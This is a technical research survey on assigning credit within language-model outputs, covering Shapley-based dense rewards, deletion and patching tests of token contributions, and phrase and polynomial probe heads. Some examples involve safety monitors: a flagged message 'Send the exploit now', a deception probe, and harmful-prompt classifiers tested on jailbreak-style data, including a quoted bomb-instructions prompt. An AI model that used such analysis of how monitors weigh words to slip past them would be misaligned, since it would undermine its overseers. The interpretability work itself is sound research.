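*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to split a reward model's score among the tokens, phrases or sentences of an answer. To score a subset of these units, it replaces the others with empty spaces and runs the reward model on the result. The model being trained receives each unit's Shapley value as a reward when it finishes writing that unit. Exact values for $N$ units would need $2^N$ evaluations, so *SCAR* groups units in a hierarchy, which reduces the number to the order of $N^2$. Even so, 1,000 training steps on a summarisation task took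 48 GPU-hours with tokens as units, compared with 7 for phrases.

One example is a film review that calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but the story "powerful and moving". "Moving" gets +4.0 and "powerful" +2.2. "Sit" gets −1.8, more than three times the penalty for "disturbing". "Sit" is not a negative word, so its score probably reflects the phrase around it.

On film reviews, models trained with *SCAR* earned an average reward of 9.27, compared with 6.86 when the whole reward came at the end. Spreading the reward evenly over all tokens gave 7.73, so part of the gain may come just from giving some reward before the end. On summaries judged by another language model, *SCAR* won 61.2% of comparisons against the usual method.

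In *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply a softmax to SHAP or LIME scores for single tokens, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. They use these shares to divide the reward among the tokens. An outer search chooses how much weight each source of credit gets. On one dataset of helpful answers, SHAP alone raised the win rate against the untrained starting model from 48.7% to 54.0%. On another dataset, SHAP alone lowered the win rate from 57.6% to 53.8%, but a combination of SHAP and LIME chosen by the search reached 64.8%.

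Both papers claim that dividing the reward among tokens does not change which model is optimal. The proof in *SCAR* shows that the per-token rewards add up to the original reward for every finished answer. The same would be true if the first token received the whole reward, so the proof gives no reason to prefer Shapley values. It also doesn't guarantee that training moves in the right direction. PPO, the training algorithm in both studies, calculates a token's credit from the rewards that arrive from that token onwards. This is safe only if later tokens cannot change rewards that the model has already received, but they can when words interact.

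Suppose the model has written "not" and must choose between "good" and "bad". We keep the scores from the earlier example and add $f(\text{bad})=-3$ and $f(\text{not bad})=1$.

| Next word | Reward of the finished text | Shapley value of "not" | Shapley value of the next word | Change in score when the word is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | −2 | −2.75 | +0.75 | −1.5 |
| bad | +1 | +1.75 | −0.75 | +1.5 |

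"Not bad" is a better text than "not good", but at the second word the Shapley value is positive for "good" and negative for "bad". The credit for choosing "bad" goes to "not", which the model wrote before it made that choice. In two of their three tasks, Cao and colleagues mix 80% Shapley credit with 20% of the final reward. With that mix, "good" gets +0.2 and "bad" gets −0.4, so "good" is still wrongly ranked above "bad". Using phrases as units avoids this if both words are in the same phrase, but not if the negation is a sentence away.

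The softmax in Koo and colleagues' method creates another problem. When the total reward is negative, the most helpful token gets the largest penalty. In "not good", the softmax turns the Shapley values of −2.75 for "not" and 0.75 for "good" into shares of about 3% and 97%. The total reward is −2, so "good" gets −1.94 and "not" only −0.06. This happens to discourage the right word here, but only by chance.

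The last column of the table gives correct credit. It is the score after the new word minus the score before it, so it depends only on what the model has written so far. However, the reward model has to score unfinished answers, which it may do badly. *SCAR* depends on a similar ability, since it scores texts with gaps.

Position contributions from a left-to-right model also avoid most of the problem. Later words cannot change an earlier token's score, although they do change the factor $1/T$ that mean pooling applies to it. In our example, "good" after "not" contributes −2, so the penalty falls at the right step. Neither study tests this kind of credit, and both use fine-tuned reward models.

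*ShapE-GRPO* (2026) uses Shapley values, which average over all orders of the parts, to divide a reward among several candidate answers to the same prompt. It criticises many token-level methods for splitting rewards heuristically. Averaging over all orders suits a set of candidates, which has no order, but a language model writes its words in only one order.

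## Testing contributions by changing the text and the network

A heatmap of "not good" colours "good" red and leaves "not" white, although deleting "not" would reverse the classification. To find words whose effect the heatmap misses, a developer can delete each word in turn, run the language model again and compare the change in score with the word's contribution. Under mean pooling, the contributions predict the part of this change that comes from removing the word's vectors from the average, but not the part that comes from changes in the other tokens' vectors.

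### The two parts of a deletion effect

Suppose we delete token $t$ and the model processes the shorter text, giving each remaining token $j$ a new score $a'_j$. The deletion effect is the old mean token score minus the new one:

$$m-\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j\ne t}a'_j=\frac{a_t-m}{T-1}+\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j\ne t}(a_j-a'_j).$$

The first term is the removal effect with the other hidden states held fixed. The second term is the sum of the changes in the other tokens' scores, so it measures how much the deleted word affected the output through those tokens. In a left-to-right model, only the scores of later tokens can change.

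If a word has $k$ tokens with a mean score of $m_S$, the first term becomes $k(m_S-m)/(T-k)$. The second term sums over the tokens outside the word and divides by $T-k$.

"Send the exploit now" had token scores of 0.4, −0.2, 3.0 and 0.8, with a mean of 1. Deleting "exploit" lowered the score of "now" from 0.8 to −0.1. Suppose that deleting "Send" lowers "exploit" from 3.0 to 1.5 and "now" from 0.8 to 0.5, because the text is no longer a request. Suppose also that deleting "the" changes no other score.

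| Deleted word | Contribution | First term | Second term | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| the | −0.05 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| exploit | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| now | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0 | −0.07 |

Deleting "Send" lowers the score by 0.40, even though "Send" contributes little and the first term alone would give an increase. The score falls because "exploit" adds much less to it without a request in front.

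The first term puts single tokens in the same order as their contributions, so any difference in order comes from the second term. In this example, the rank correlation between contributions and deletion effects is 0.8 (1 would mean identical orders), but the word with the second-largest deletion effect is only third out of four in the heatmap. I would therefore report the two terms separately as well as the correlation.

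### Running the test

1. Choose texts that played no part in fitting the head, including some near the decision threshold. Compute the contributions and store every token score.
2. Delete one word at a time, together with the space before it, and run the model up to the layer that the head reads. Keep the prompt, the chat template and the rule for choosing which tokens to average.
3. Record the change in score and split it into the two terms. If the deletion changes how a neighbouring word splits into tokens, record only the total.
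4. Within each text, compare the order of the contributions with the order of the deletion effects. To compare signs, use $a_t-m$, because a word with a slightly positive contribution can lower the average.
5. Repeat the comparison with the controls described below.

Deleting the last token in the average is a way to check the code. In a left-to-right model, this deletion doesn't change the contributions of the other tokens in the average, so its effect must equal $(a_t-m)/(T-1)$ apart from rounding.

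The deletion test takes less computation than one full run per word. Hidden states before the deleted word do not change, so the model can reuse them and process only the rest of the text. For a 200-word text with one token per word, this halves the work on average. If the head reads layer 12 of 32, the model can also stop there, and all 200 deletions take about as much computation as 38 full runs.

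It is better to measure the change in the score than in the probability. A confident classifier's probability barely changes when its score does, so an important word can look unimportant. *AISA* (2026), a safety assistant for highway construction, uses the probability, deleting single words and recording how far a probe's probability for its predicted class falls.

Several standard measures summarise the comparison. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) defines one as the Kendall correlation between an explanation and the single-word deletion effects. This is the share of word pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, which is 0.67 for "Send the exploit now". Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the highest-ranked words, in steps from the top 10% to all words. Sufficiency is the drop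 when only the highest-ranked words remain.

Sufficiency is hard to interpret under mean pooling. If we keep only "exploit" and its token score stays at 3.0, the mean token score rises from 1 to 3, so the "drop" is −2. A low value normally counts as good, but here it is low mostly because removing the low-scoring words raises the average.

Deletion tests also favour explanations that work by deletion. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that Value Zeroing should in theory do best on these tests, because it already measures the effect of zeroing parts of the input. A low score for contributions therefore shows that they predict the effects of deletion poorly, but they can still be a correct account of the head's sum.

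Deleting a word also measures its effect only while all the other words are present. If a message contains both "exploit" and "malware", deleting either one may change little because the other still signals an attack. Deleting related words together shows whether this is the case.

### When deletion leaves unnatural text

Deleting tokens can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data, so the score may change because the text is odd rather than because evidence is missing. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) raises this objection to tests that remove whole tokens and proposes weakening tokens instead.

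The problem appears to be worse for unmodified models than for fine-tuned ones. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) compared a Gemma-2b fine-tuned for classification with an off-the-shelf, instruction-tuned Gemma-2b. Both models predict a label as their next word, without a pooled head. They edited 10% to 50% of the tokens in film-review sentences and counted a result as unnatural if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The ranges cover three attribution methods for choosing which tokens to edit.

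| Edit | Unnatural for the fine-tuned model | Unnatural for the off-the-shelf model |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the tokens | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Insert an "unknown" token | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |
| Insert a mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Block attention to the tokens | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Have another language model rewrite them | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

Deleting one word from a long text should do much less damage than these edits. The low figures for the fine-tuned model also don't rule out that odd text affected its classifications, since fine-tuning can make a model's probabilities less sensitive to such changes.

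The type of edit also affected which attribution method performed best. All the edits gave similar rankings of the methods for the fine-tuned model, but for the off-the-shelf model, only the edits from the three rewriting models gave closely matching rankings. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that results depend on whether a test masks or replaces tokens, and recommends comparing methods under identical edits.

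Deleting a word can make a message read awkwardly, and how much this matters depends on what the user wants to know. Deleting "exploit" is the right way to test whether a monitor would have flagged the message without that word, even if the result is awkward. But if the user wants to know whether "exploit" supplied the evidence for the flag, the awkwardness could also explain a change in the monitor's score. A developer can check for this by running the model's remaining layers to get the edited text's probability, then comparing it with the probabilities of ordinary texts.

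Replacing a word with a single token keeps $T$ fixed, so the change in score becomes

$$\frac{a_t-a'_t}{T}+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j\ne t}(a_j-a'_j).$$

The first term is now the old token's contribution minus the new token's. This difference is close to the old token's contribution if the new token scores near zero, but a mask token may not. Left-to-right models are usually trained without a mask token, so a developer who adds one has no reason to expect it to score near zero.

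Blocking attention to a word measures only the word's effect through the other tokens. Every other position loses access to the word in all layers up to the head, but the word's own hidden state stays in the average. The result is therefore $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j\ne t}(a_j-a'_j)$. Unlike deletion, this keeps the words and their positions the same, although the attention pattern is still unusual.

Replacing a word with plausible substitutes keeps the text natural. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a method that averages the prediction over the values a missing part could take, given the rest of the input. For words, a developer could draw ten substitutes from a model that sees the text on both sides and average the resulting scores. But a model filling the gap in a message about hacking may well propose "malware" for "exploit". The score will then barely change because the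 context already implied something similar, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the word was irrelevant.

The rewriting models in Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's experiment are unsuitable for measuring a single word's effect. They are designed to flip the label, so they may produce a substitute that pushes the score strongly in the opposite direction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that such a model could exploit shortcuts in the classifier.

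For most heatmaps, deleting a word is a good first test, and replacing it with a neutral substitute is a good second one. When the two tests disagree about a word, it is worth reading the edited texts. Some tokens need special care under either test. In a model such as LLaMA2-7B, deleting the first full stop could move a massive activation to a different token, and the resulting jump in the score would not reflect the sentence's content.

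### Comparing the result with controls

A fall in the score after deleting the highest-ranked words means little unless it is compared with the effect of deleting other words. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), researchers removed parts of Qwen3-4B's written reasoning on mathematics problems and had the model answer again. Removing the parts with the highest values of a token score called NormLP reduced correctness only 1.5% more than removing random parts of the same length on one dataset, and 1.1% more on another. Without the random deletions, the reduction might have looked like strong support for NormLP.

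Random words should resemble the words they are compared with. Common words such as "the" are a poor comparison for a rare noun, because removing a rare noun may disrupt the text more, whatever its contribution. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which probes the output vectors of Pythia-160M, matches its random tokens on frequency, length, vector size, spacing and token type. It uses 20 random draws, so the smallest possible $p$-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, and stronger evidence would need more draws. For deletion tests, I would also match position, because early words have more later tokens to influence.

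A lexicon baseline gives each word the same weight in every context. If its weights predict the deletion effects as well as the contributions do, the heatmap adds little to a word list. The baseline also shows how much of the task requires context. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that word-count classifiers do well on some standard safety benchmarks, especially when the training and test data share distinctive keywords. Their accuracy drops substantially when the test data lacks those keywords. A mean-pooled head that does well on an ordinary test set may therefore also rely on keywords, and testing it without them would help reveal this.

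For the third control, a developer shuffles the labels of the training texts, fits a new head to the same vectors and repeats the whole test. The new head has learned nothing about the task, but its contributions can still predict its own deletion effects, because the first term depends only on its own token scores. If the correlations are equally strong for both heads, the agreement comes from averaging and the language model, and doesn't show that the real head uses sensible words. The developer can also compare the two heads' heatmaps. If those from the shuffled head seem just as convincing, readers are probably supplying the patterns themselves.

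Shuffling the labels of whole texts breaks the link between words and labels. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) instead gives each distinct word a random grammatical label, so the same word always has the same label. A probe that only recognises individual words can learn these labels as easily as the real ones, so this control measures memorisation. It suits probes that classify single words better than it suits a head that classifies whole texts.

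No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the token contributions of a mean-pooled probe on a frozen model with the effects of deleting words. McKenzie and colleagues deleted "emergency", but only in one prompt and with a different pooling rule. Bajwa and Poesio's probes would be good candidates for a first experiment, because they are mean-pooled, come with heatmaps and use a frozen model that anyone can run. The closest evidence comes from two studies that changed the inside of the network instead of the text.

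### Patching the parts of a reward model

For *reward-lens*, Nadaf compared exact contributions with interventions in two fine-tuned, last-token reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention step and a small network, which gives 64 components to compare.

Nadaf measures a component's effect by patching. He runs the model on the better of two answers to a prompt, but replaces one component's output with the output it gave on the worse answer. All later layers then recompute, and the change in the reward is the patching effect. Computing contributions takes about 10 seconds per pair of answers, while patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes.

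The following rank correlations compare the sizes of the contributions with the sizes of the patching effects, ignoring signs:

| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 ($p$ = 0.0002) | −0.282 ($p$ = 0.024) |
| Correctness | −0.255 ($p$ = 0.042) | +0.125 ($p$ = 0.325) |
| Safety | −0.067 ($p$ = 0.598) | +0.075 ($p$ = 0.556) |
| **Mean** | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Four of the six correlations are negative. Three are statistically significant, all of them negative.

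On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the small networks in the last three layers had the largest contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. When measured by patching, however, the largest effects came from the small networks in the first two layers, at 30.31 and 11.53, and the attention step in the first layer, at 6.09.

Large patching effects in early layers are unsurprising. A component's contribution includes only what it adds directly to the final vector, while patching also includes everything that later layers do with its output. This indirect part can be very large in the first layer, because every later layer depends on the first layer's output. The deletion formula separates a word's effect in much the same way, with the indirect part in the second term.

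Nadaf attributes the small effects in late layers to redundancy, since parallel parts of the network can compensate for a missing component. Redundancy cannot explain the result for the last small network, because only a normalisation step and the head come after it. Its contribution of 5.60 appears to be the difference between the two answers. If so, patching it at the last token should change the reward by roughly that amount.

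The way the code lines up the two answers may be responsible. It copies a component's output only at positions that exist in both texts. If the worse answer is shorter, the last token of the better answer keeps its original output, so patching the last layer cannot affect the reward. If the worse answer is longer, the last token of the better answer receives an output from partway through the worse one. The correlations may partly reflect this mismatch.

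The correlations also call for caution because each comes from a single pair of answers, although the study computed contributions for about 695 pairs per model. The $p$-values treat the 64 components as independent, but each layer builds on the previous ones. One extreme component can also strongly affect a correlation. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is +0.42 and significant, while the rank correlation is only +0.125.

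The contributions are also approximate. They leave out the final normalisation, which the models apply before the head. For ArmoRM, they are computed with the average of 19 weight vectors, one per quality criterion, whereas the model combines the criteria with weights that depend on the prompt.

The study is a good reason not to treat an exact contribution as the effect of an intervention. It is weak evidence of how much the two usually differ, particularly for words, which Nadaf did not test.

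### Changing features inside GPT-2

Xie and Al-Moubayed used more examples and more controls in their sentiment test of SHAP on a frozen GPT-2 Small. Their linear probe read 32,768 sparse-autoencoder features from layer 7 and was 76.1% accurate on validation data. A nonlinear probe was 73.5% accurate using only 116 features that were active often enough and had nonzero weights in the linear probe.

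They either ablated a feature, setting its activation to zero, or steered it, adding a fixed amount to its activation. The autoencoder then turned the changed features back into a hidden state, and GPT-2 continued from there. Because the autoencoder changes the hidden state slightly even without an intervention, they compared every result with a run that used the autoencoder but edited no features. They measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

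This tests whether GPT-2 itself uses a feature, not whether the probe does. Because the probe is linear, zeroing one of its inputs always changes its score by exactly the weight times the activation. Popovič and Färber likewise say that their token scores explain the probe's decision rather than the language model's computation. An explanation of the probe can therefore be perfectly accurate even when the correlation with GPT-2's preference is weak.

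The correlations with the size of the effect were weak, at most 0.28 when steering changed only the last token. With both probes, the correlations for SHAP remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Averaged SHAP values did not predict the direction of the effect for either probe. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the experiment with ten random draws of 20 features each, none of the 150 tests was significant after the correction. Samples of 20 are too small to rule out a moderate relationship, but the repeated experiment also shows that a single lucky draw could easily mislead.

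Another comparison asked whether SHAP values for one sentence predict effects in that sentence better than SHAP values averaged over 2,000 sentences. At first the single-sentence values seemed far better at predicting the size of the effects, with a mean rank correlation of 0.41 against −0.27 for the linear probe. But many features with high averages are inactive in any given sentence, and zeroing an inactive feature has no effect. Restricting the comparison to active features removed the advantage:

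| Probe | Size, one sentence | Size, average | Direction, one sentence | Direction, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Nonlinear | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The single-sentence values still predicted direction better, but mainly because the averages tended to point the wrong way. Tests of word contributions should therefore compare signs within each text before averaging the results. Anyone using a word's average contribution across texts should test that average separately.

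Xie and Al-Moubayed also used their edited sentences to check whether the measurement could detect a known change. Deleting a sentence's only sentiment word moved GPT-2's preference in the expected direction in 77% of cases, and adding a clause with a sentiment word did so in 70%. The measurement was wrong in the remaining cases, so even a perfect explanation would have looked partly unfaithful. A word-deletion test can easily include the same check by editing a few texts whose correct change in score is obvious and seeing whether the classifier responds as it should.

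The lexicon baseline reached 62.9% accuracy, about 13 percentage points below the linear probe. The 20 features with the highest average SHAP values were also barely correlated with the presence of sentiment words (mean correlation 0.06). The probe therefore did more than detect words from the sentiment list, though a baseline using the full vocabulary would have been a harder test.

Another intervention is to remove the probe's whole direction from the hidden states. The information can still remain in other directions, as in the two-channel example, so *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends fitting a new probe to the altered hidden states before interpreting the result. If the new probe still works, the experiment has not tested whether the model depends on the information.

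## Heads and explanations that represent interactions

A deletion test can reveal that "not" reversed a classification, but a heatmap with one number per word cannot show that "not" and "good" acted together. To represent such interactions, a developer can replace the head with one that scores phrases or includes product terms. A developer can also keep the existing classifier and measure joint effects by masking groups of words, but this can take tens of thousands of model runs for a single text.

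### One coefficient per phrase

The negation problem arises because "good" must have the same score after "not" as after "very". Giving "not good" its own score solves this. Classifiers based on n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, have long worked this way, but they lack training data for many phrases. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{12}$ three-word phrases. In one dataset of financial news, 91% of the three-word phrases in the training texts appear only once, and a phrase absent from those texts gets no useful score.

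Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, use a language model to fill this gap. Their method is called Aug-Linear, or Aug-GAM in the preprint, *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (2022). It has four steps:

1. Split the text into n-grams, using whole words. Cross-validation picks the phrase length.
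2. Run each n-gram through the language model on its own, as if it were the whole text, and average its hidden states into one vector $\phi(x_i)$.
3. Add up the vectors of all the n-grams in the text.
4. Fit a linear head to the sum, with a penalty on squared weights.

The score is

$$s=b+w\cdot\sum_i\phi(x_i)=b+\sum_i w\cdot\phi(x_i).$$

The head has one weight per coordinate, regardless of the number of phrases. Each phrase's coefficient $w\cdot\phi(x_i)$ is the same in every text, because the model processes each phrase on its own. A developer can therefore store all the coefficients in a dictionary and classify new texts without the language model. If a phrase is missing from the dictionary, the developer runs the model once on that phrase.

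With the earlier invented scores, the dictionary might contain −0.5 for "not", 3 for "good" and −4.5 for "not good". The last entry equals the interaction between the two words. If the dictionary includes single words as well as phrases, a phrase's coefficient is what the combination adds beyond its words, so a reader has to add all three entries to get the full effect of "not good", which is −2.

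The exact effect of deleting a word can also be calculated from the dictionary. If the dictionary contains single words and two-word phrases, deleting "exploit" from "Send the exploit now" removes the coefficients of "exploit", "the exploit" and "exploit now", and adds the coefficient of "the now". The rest of the sum stays the same.

### How much accuracy phrase scores cost

The main results use embeddings from BERT models that were already fine-tuned for each task. The preprint also tested an unmodified BERT, which is the relevant case for a frozen classifier. These are the accuracies in percent:

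| Classifier | Financial news | Rotten Tomatoes | SST2 | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of n-grams, no language model | 85.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 | 89.0 |
| Aug-Linear, unmodified BERT | 84.1 | 78.1 | 82.8 | 67.1 |
| Aug-Linear, fine-tuned BERT | 92.8 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 89.5 |
| Fine-tuned BERT reading the whole text | 98.0 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

Rotten Tomatoes and SST2 contain film reviews, and Emotion contains tweets. With fine-tuned embeddings, Aug-Linear beat plain n-grams on every dataset and scored four to six points below the full BERT classifier. It beat plain n-grams only on Rotten Tomatoes when the embeddings were unmodified, and on Emotion it did 22 points worse.

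The preprint reports the opposite for DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. The unmodified version did better than the "fine-tuned" one on three of the four datasets, including Emotion (87.5 against 68.8). I suspect the two rows are swapped. The exception is financial news. The name of the "fine-tuned" model used there indicates that its developers trained it to extract relations, so it would have had little advantage on that dataset.

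BERT is small and old, and Singh and colleagues report that larger models tended to give better embeddings, so a current frozen model might do much better than the second row of the table. In the preprint, they also tried Instructor, an embedding model that takes a written description of the task, without fine-tuning it on these datasets. It reached 84.7% on SST2 and 80.0% on Rotten Tomatoes, better than unmodified BERT, but only 76.1% on financial news.

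The coefficients agree fairly well with human judgement. In an SST2 model fitted to single words and two-word phrases, the coefficients had a rank correlation of 0.63 with people's sentiment ratings, compared with 0.39 for plain n-grams. For three-word phrases such as "not very amusing", which the head had not been fitted to, the correlation was 0.71. Plain n-grams reached only 0.49 even when fitted to three-word phrases. But the embeddings came from a BERT fine-tuned on SST2, whose training set includes many labelled phrases, so BERT may have learned the sentiment of some of these three-word phrases during fine-tuning.

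### Words that are far apart

A phrase score cannot represent an interaction between words that never appear in the same phrase. Singh and colleagues found an example when they predicted brain activity from the words a person was hearing. Two small brain regions seemed to respond when the person heard both "says" and either "me" or "you", but these words can be far apart in a sentence. A decision tree, which can check for one word and then for the other, predicted activity in both regions better than Aug-Linear, although its correlations with the measured activity were only 0.35 and 0.36.

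Longer phrases are not an easy fix. The brain data used 20 words of context, so a 20-word phrase would always contain both words. But according to the preprint, the average correlation across the brain fell from 0.062 with phrases of up to 10 words to 0.056 with phrases of up to 20.

The T-shirt scenario in Bajwa and Poesio's deception test has the same structure. Whether "polyester" is a lie depends on the system prompt, several sentences earlier. Aug-Linear gives the reply the same score either way, whereas their probe usually distinguished the two versions.

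### Adding products to the head

A mean-pooled linear head can give a bonus for two facts together only if the language model has already combined them in some hidden state. A quadratic head can combine them itself. With $z$ for the mean of the hidden states and $Q$ for a symmetric matrix of weights, one for each product of two coordinates, the score is

$$s=b+u\cdot z+z^{\top}Qz.$$

Replacing $z$ with the average it stands for gives

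$$s=b+\sum_{t}\left(\frac{u\cdot h_t}{T}+\frac{h_t^{\top}Qh_t}{T^2}\right)+\sum_{i<j}\frac{2\,h_i^{\top}Qh_j}{T^2}.$$

The split is still exact, but it now has one term per token and one per pair of tokens. A 200-token text has 200 single-token terms and 19,900 pair terms. Each pair term is the interaction between two hidden states when we replace them with zeros and keep $T$ fixed.

If the head standardises $z$ first, the fold needs one extra step. For a head $k+v\cdot x+x^{\top}Px$ with $x=(z-\mu)/\sigma$, the folded parts are

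$$Q_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}}{\sigma_i\sigma_j},\qquad u=\frac{v}{\sigma}-2Q\mu,\qquad b=k-\frac{v}{\sigma}\cdot\mu+\mu^{\top}Q\mu.$$

Leaving out $-2Q\mu$ would give every single-token term the wrong value.

The film review scored 1.5 under its linear head. Suppose we add the product $-0.5\,z_1z_2$, which lowers the score of reviews that contain both praise and criticism. The pooled vector is $(2,2)$, so the product subtracts 2 and the score becomes −0.5. The single terms are on the diagonal of this table, and the pair terms are above it:

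| | sharp | witty | mess |
|---|---|---|---|
| **sharp** | 1.33 | −0.11 | −0.56 |
| **witty** | | 2.11 | −1.11 |
| **mess** | | | −1.67 |

These six numbers cancel, apart from rounding, and leave the intercept of −0.5. The largest pair term belongs to "witty" and "mess".

A display with room for only one number per token can give each token half of its pair terms. The result is

$$\frac{(u+Qz)\cdot h_t}{T},$$

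or 1.00 for "sharp", 1.50 for "witty" and −2.50 for "mess". These are also the Shapley values for replacing hidden states with zeros. The vector $u+Qz$ does the job of the folded vector, but it changes from text to text, and the heatmap no longer shows which tokens interacted.

Pair terms need more care than linear contributions because their signs and ranking depend on the reference point. The pair term for tokens $i$ and $j$ with reference point $r$ is $2(h_i-r)^{\top}Q(h_j-r)/T^2$. Moving the reference point from zero to the training mean $(1,1)$ changes the term for "sharp" and "witty" from −0.11 to +0.17.

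Pair terms also shrink faster in long texts. Doubling a text's length halves the contribution of a given hidden state under a linear head, but divides a given pair term by four. Two decisive facts in a long document could therefore have almost no joint effect, even though the head has a weight for their combination.

The table also doesn't list every interaction between words. The head multiplies hidden states, and much of the interaction may already have happened inside the language model. For example, "not good" can appear as a single negative term at "good", with nothing in the cell for the pair. If a quadratic head used lookup vectors instead of hidden states, it couldn't represent which word "not" applies to. It would give "not good but long" and "good but not long" the same score, because averaging discards word order.

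### Gains from polynomial heads

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tested this kind of head on mean-pooled hidden states from four frozen models. Their classifier starts with a linear head and adds products of two, three, four and five coordinates. A full table of weights would be enormous, so they build each degree $k$ from 64 learned directions:

$$s=w_0+w_1\cdot z+\sum_{k=2}^{5}\sum_{r=1}^{64}\lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}\cdot z)^k.$$

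For hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, the quadratic part then has about 262,000 weights instead of 8.4 million. Training fits one degree at a time and keeps the weights of the lower degrees fixed, so a developer can stop at any degree and still have a working classifier.

The task was to detect harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset with many prompts written to get past safeguards. These are the F1 scores on its test set, in percent:

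| Frozen model | Linear | Bilinear | Fifth degree | Gain of fifth degree over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.70 | 87.13 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

The bilinear probe is a separate baseline that multiplies coordinates in pairs. It beat the linear probe on three of the four models, and on Llama it also beat the fifth-degree head. Much of the available gain may therefore come from these pairwise products.

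The gains on validation data, which came from the same source as the training data, did not always carry over to the test set. For Qwen, the fifth-degree head was 1.85 points better than the linear one on validation prompts but only 0.04 points better on the test set. The gain also shrank for Llama, from 2.08 to 1.24 points, but for Gemma and GPT-OSS it was larger on the test set. Oldfield and colleagues report larger gains in some individual categories of harm, with accuracy improvements of up to 10%.

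They trained on about 69,000 prompts and did not test small datasets, where they expect the products to need stronger regularisation. This gap matters because one of the main reasons to leave a model frozen is that a linear head can learn from very few labelled texts.

Oldfield and colleagues also use the degrees as a cascade. The linear head scores every prompt, and the classifier adds higher-degree terms only while the probability stays in an uncertain middle range. The cascade often performed about as well as the full polynomial while using only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear head. It also makes explanations simpler, though they do not discuss this. When the classifier stops at the linear head, the ordinary token contributions account for the whole score, so only the uncertain prompts need a table of pairs.

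### Pairs of tokens instead of pairs of neurons

The explanations in *Beyond Linear Probes* list pairs of neurons, which are coordinates of the pooled vector. The second-degree version of the Gemma classifier scored the prompt "Provide me instructions for making a nuclear bomb" at 18.11. Of the pairs the paper mentions, those with the largest positive effect each added 0.005, or about 0.03% of the score. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that these combinations are dense and hard for people to interpret. With 4,096 coordinates there are about 8.4 million pairs, so a list of the top few omits nearly all of them.

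The same quadratic term also splits by token, which they did not try. If $g_{t,r}=u_{2,r}\cdot h_t$ is the product of token $t$'s hidden state with direction $r$, the term for tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$\frac{2}{T^2}\sum_{r=1}^{64}\lambda_{2,r}\,g_{i,r}\,g_{j,r}.$$

A developer needs to store only 64 numbers per token to calculate every pair. The bomb prompt has eight words, so after merging tokens into words, its explanation would have 28 pairs instead of millions, and a reader could look at all of them.

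This becomes impractical at higher degrees. A fifth-degree term involves groups of up to five tokens, and a text of 200 tokens has about 2.6 billion such groups. The accuracy gains beyond the second degree look small, so a developer who wants explanations should probably stop there.

### Covariance pooling has no token pairs

Covariance pooling also multiplies coordinates, but it does so at each token before averaging. Sarfati and colleagues use two learned matrices, $L$ and $R$, to reduce each hidden state to two short vectors. They multiply every entry of one by every entry of the other, average these products over the text, and apply a weight matrix $W$. The score simplifies to

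$$s=b+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t^{\top}M h_t,\qquad M=LWR^{\top}.$$

This head gives each token one score, as a linear head does, but the score is quadratic in the hidden state. Despite its name, the head has no terms for pairs of tokens. A heatmap of the token scores is exact and no harder to read than the usual one.

The head can respond to two features at the same position. If the hidden state at "good" represents both praise and negation, the head can multiply them. A linear head would need the model to have a separate direction for negated praise. The multiplying head still cannot combine evidence from different positions. In the film review, averaging $-0.5$ times the product of each token's two coordinates gives −0.67, all from "witty", the only word with two nonzero coordinates. The clash between "witty" and "mess", which dominated the quadratic head's pair terms, contributes nothing.

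A true covariance would bring back pair terms because it first subtracts the mean $z$ from each hidden state. This subtracts $z^{\top}Mz$ from the score, adding $T(T-1)/2$ pair terms to the $T$ single ones. Sarfati and colleagues do not subtract the mean.

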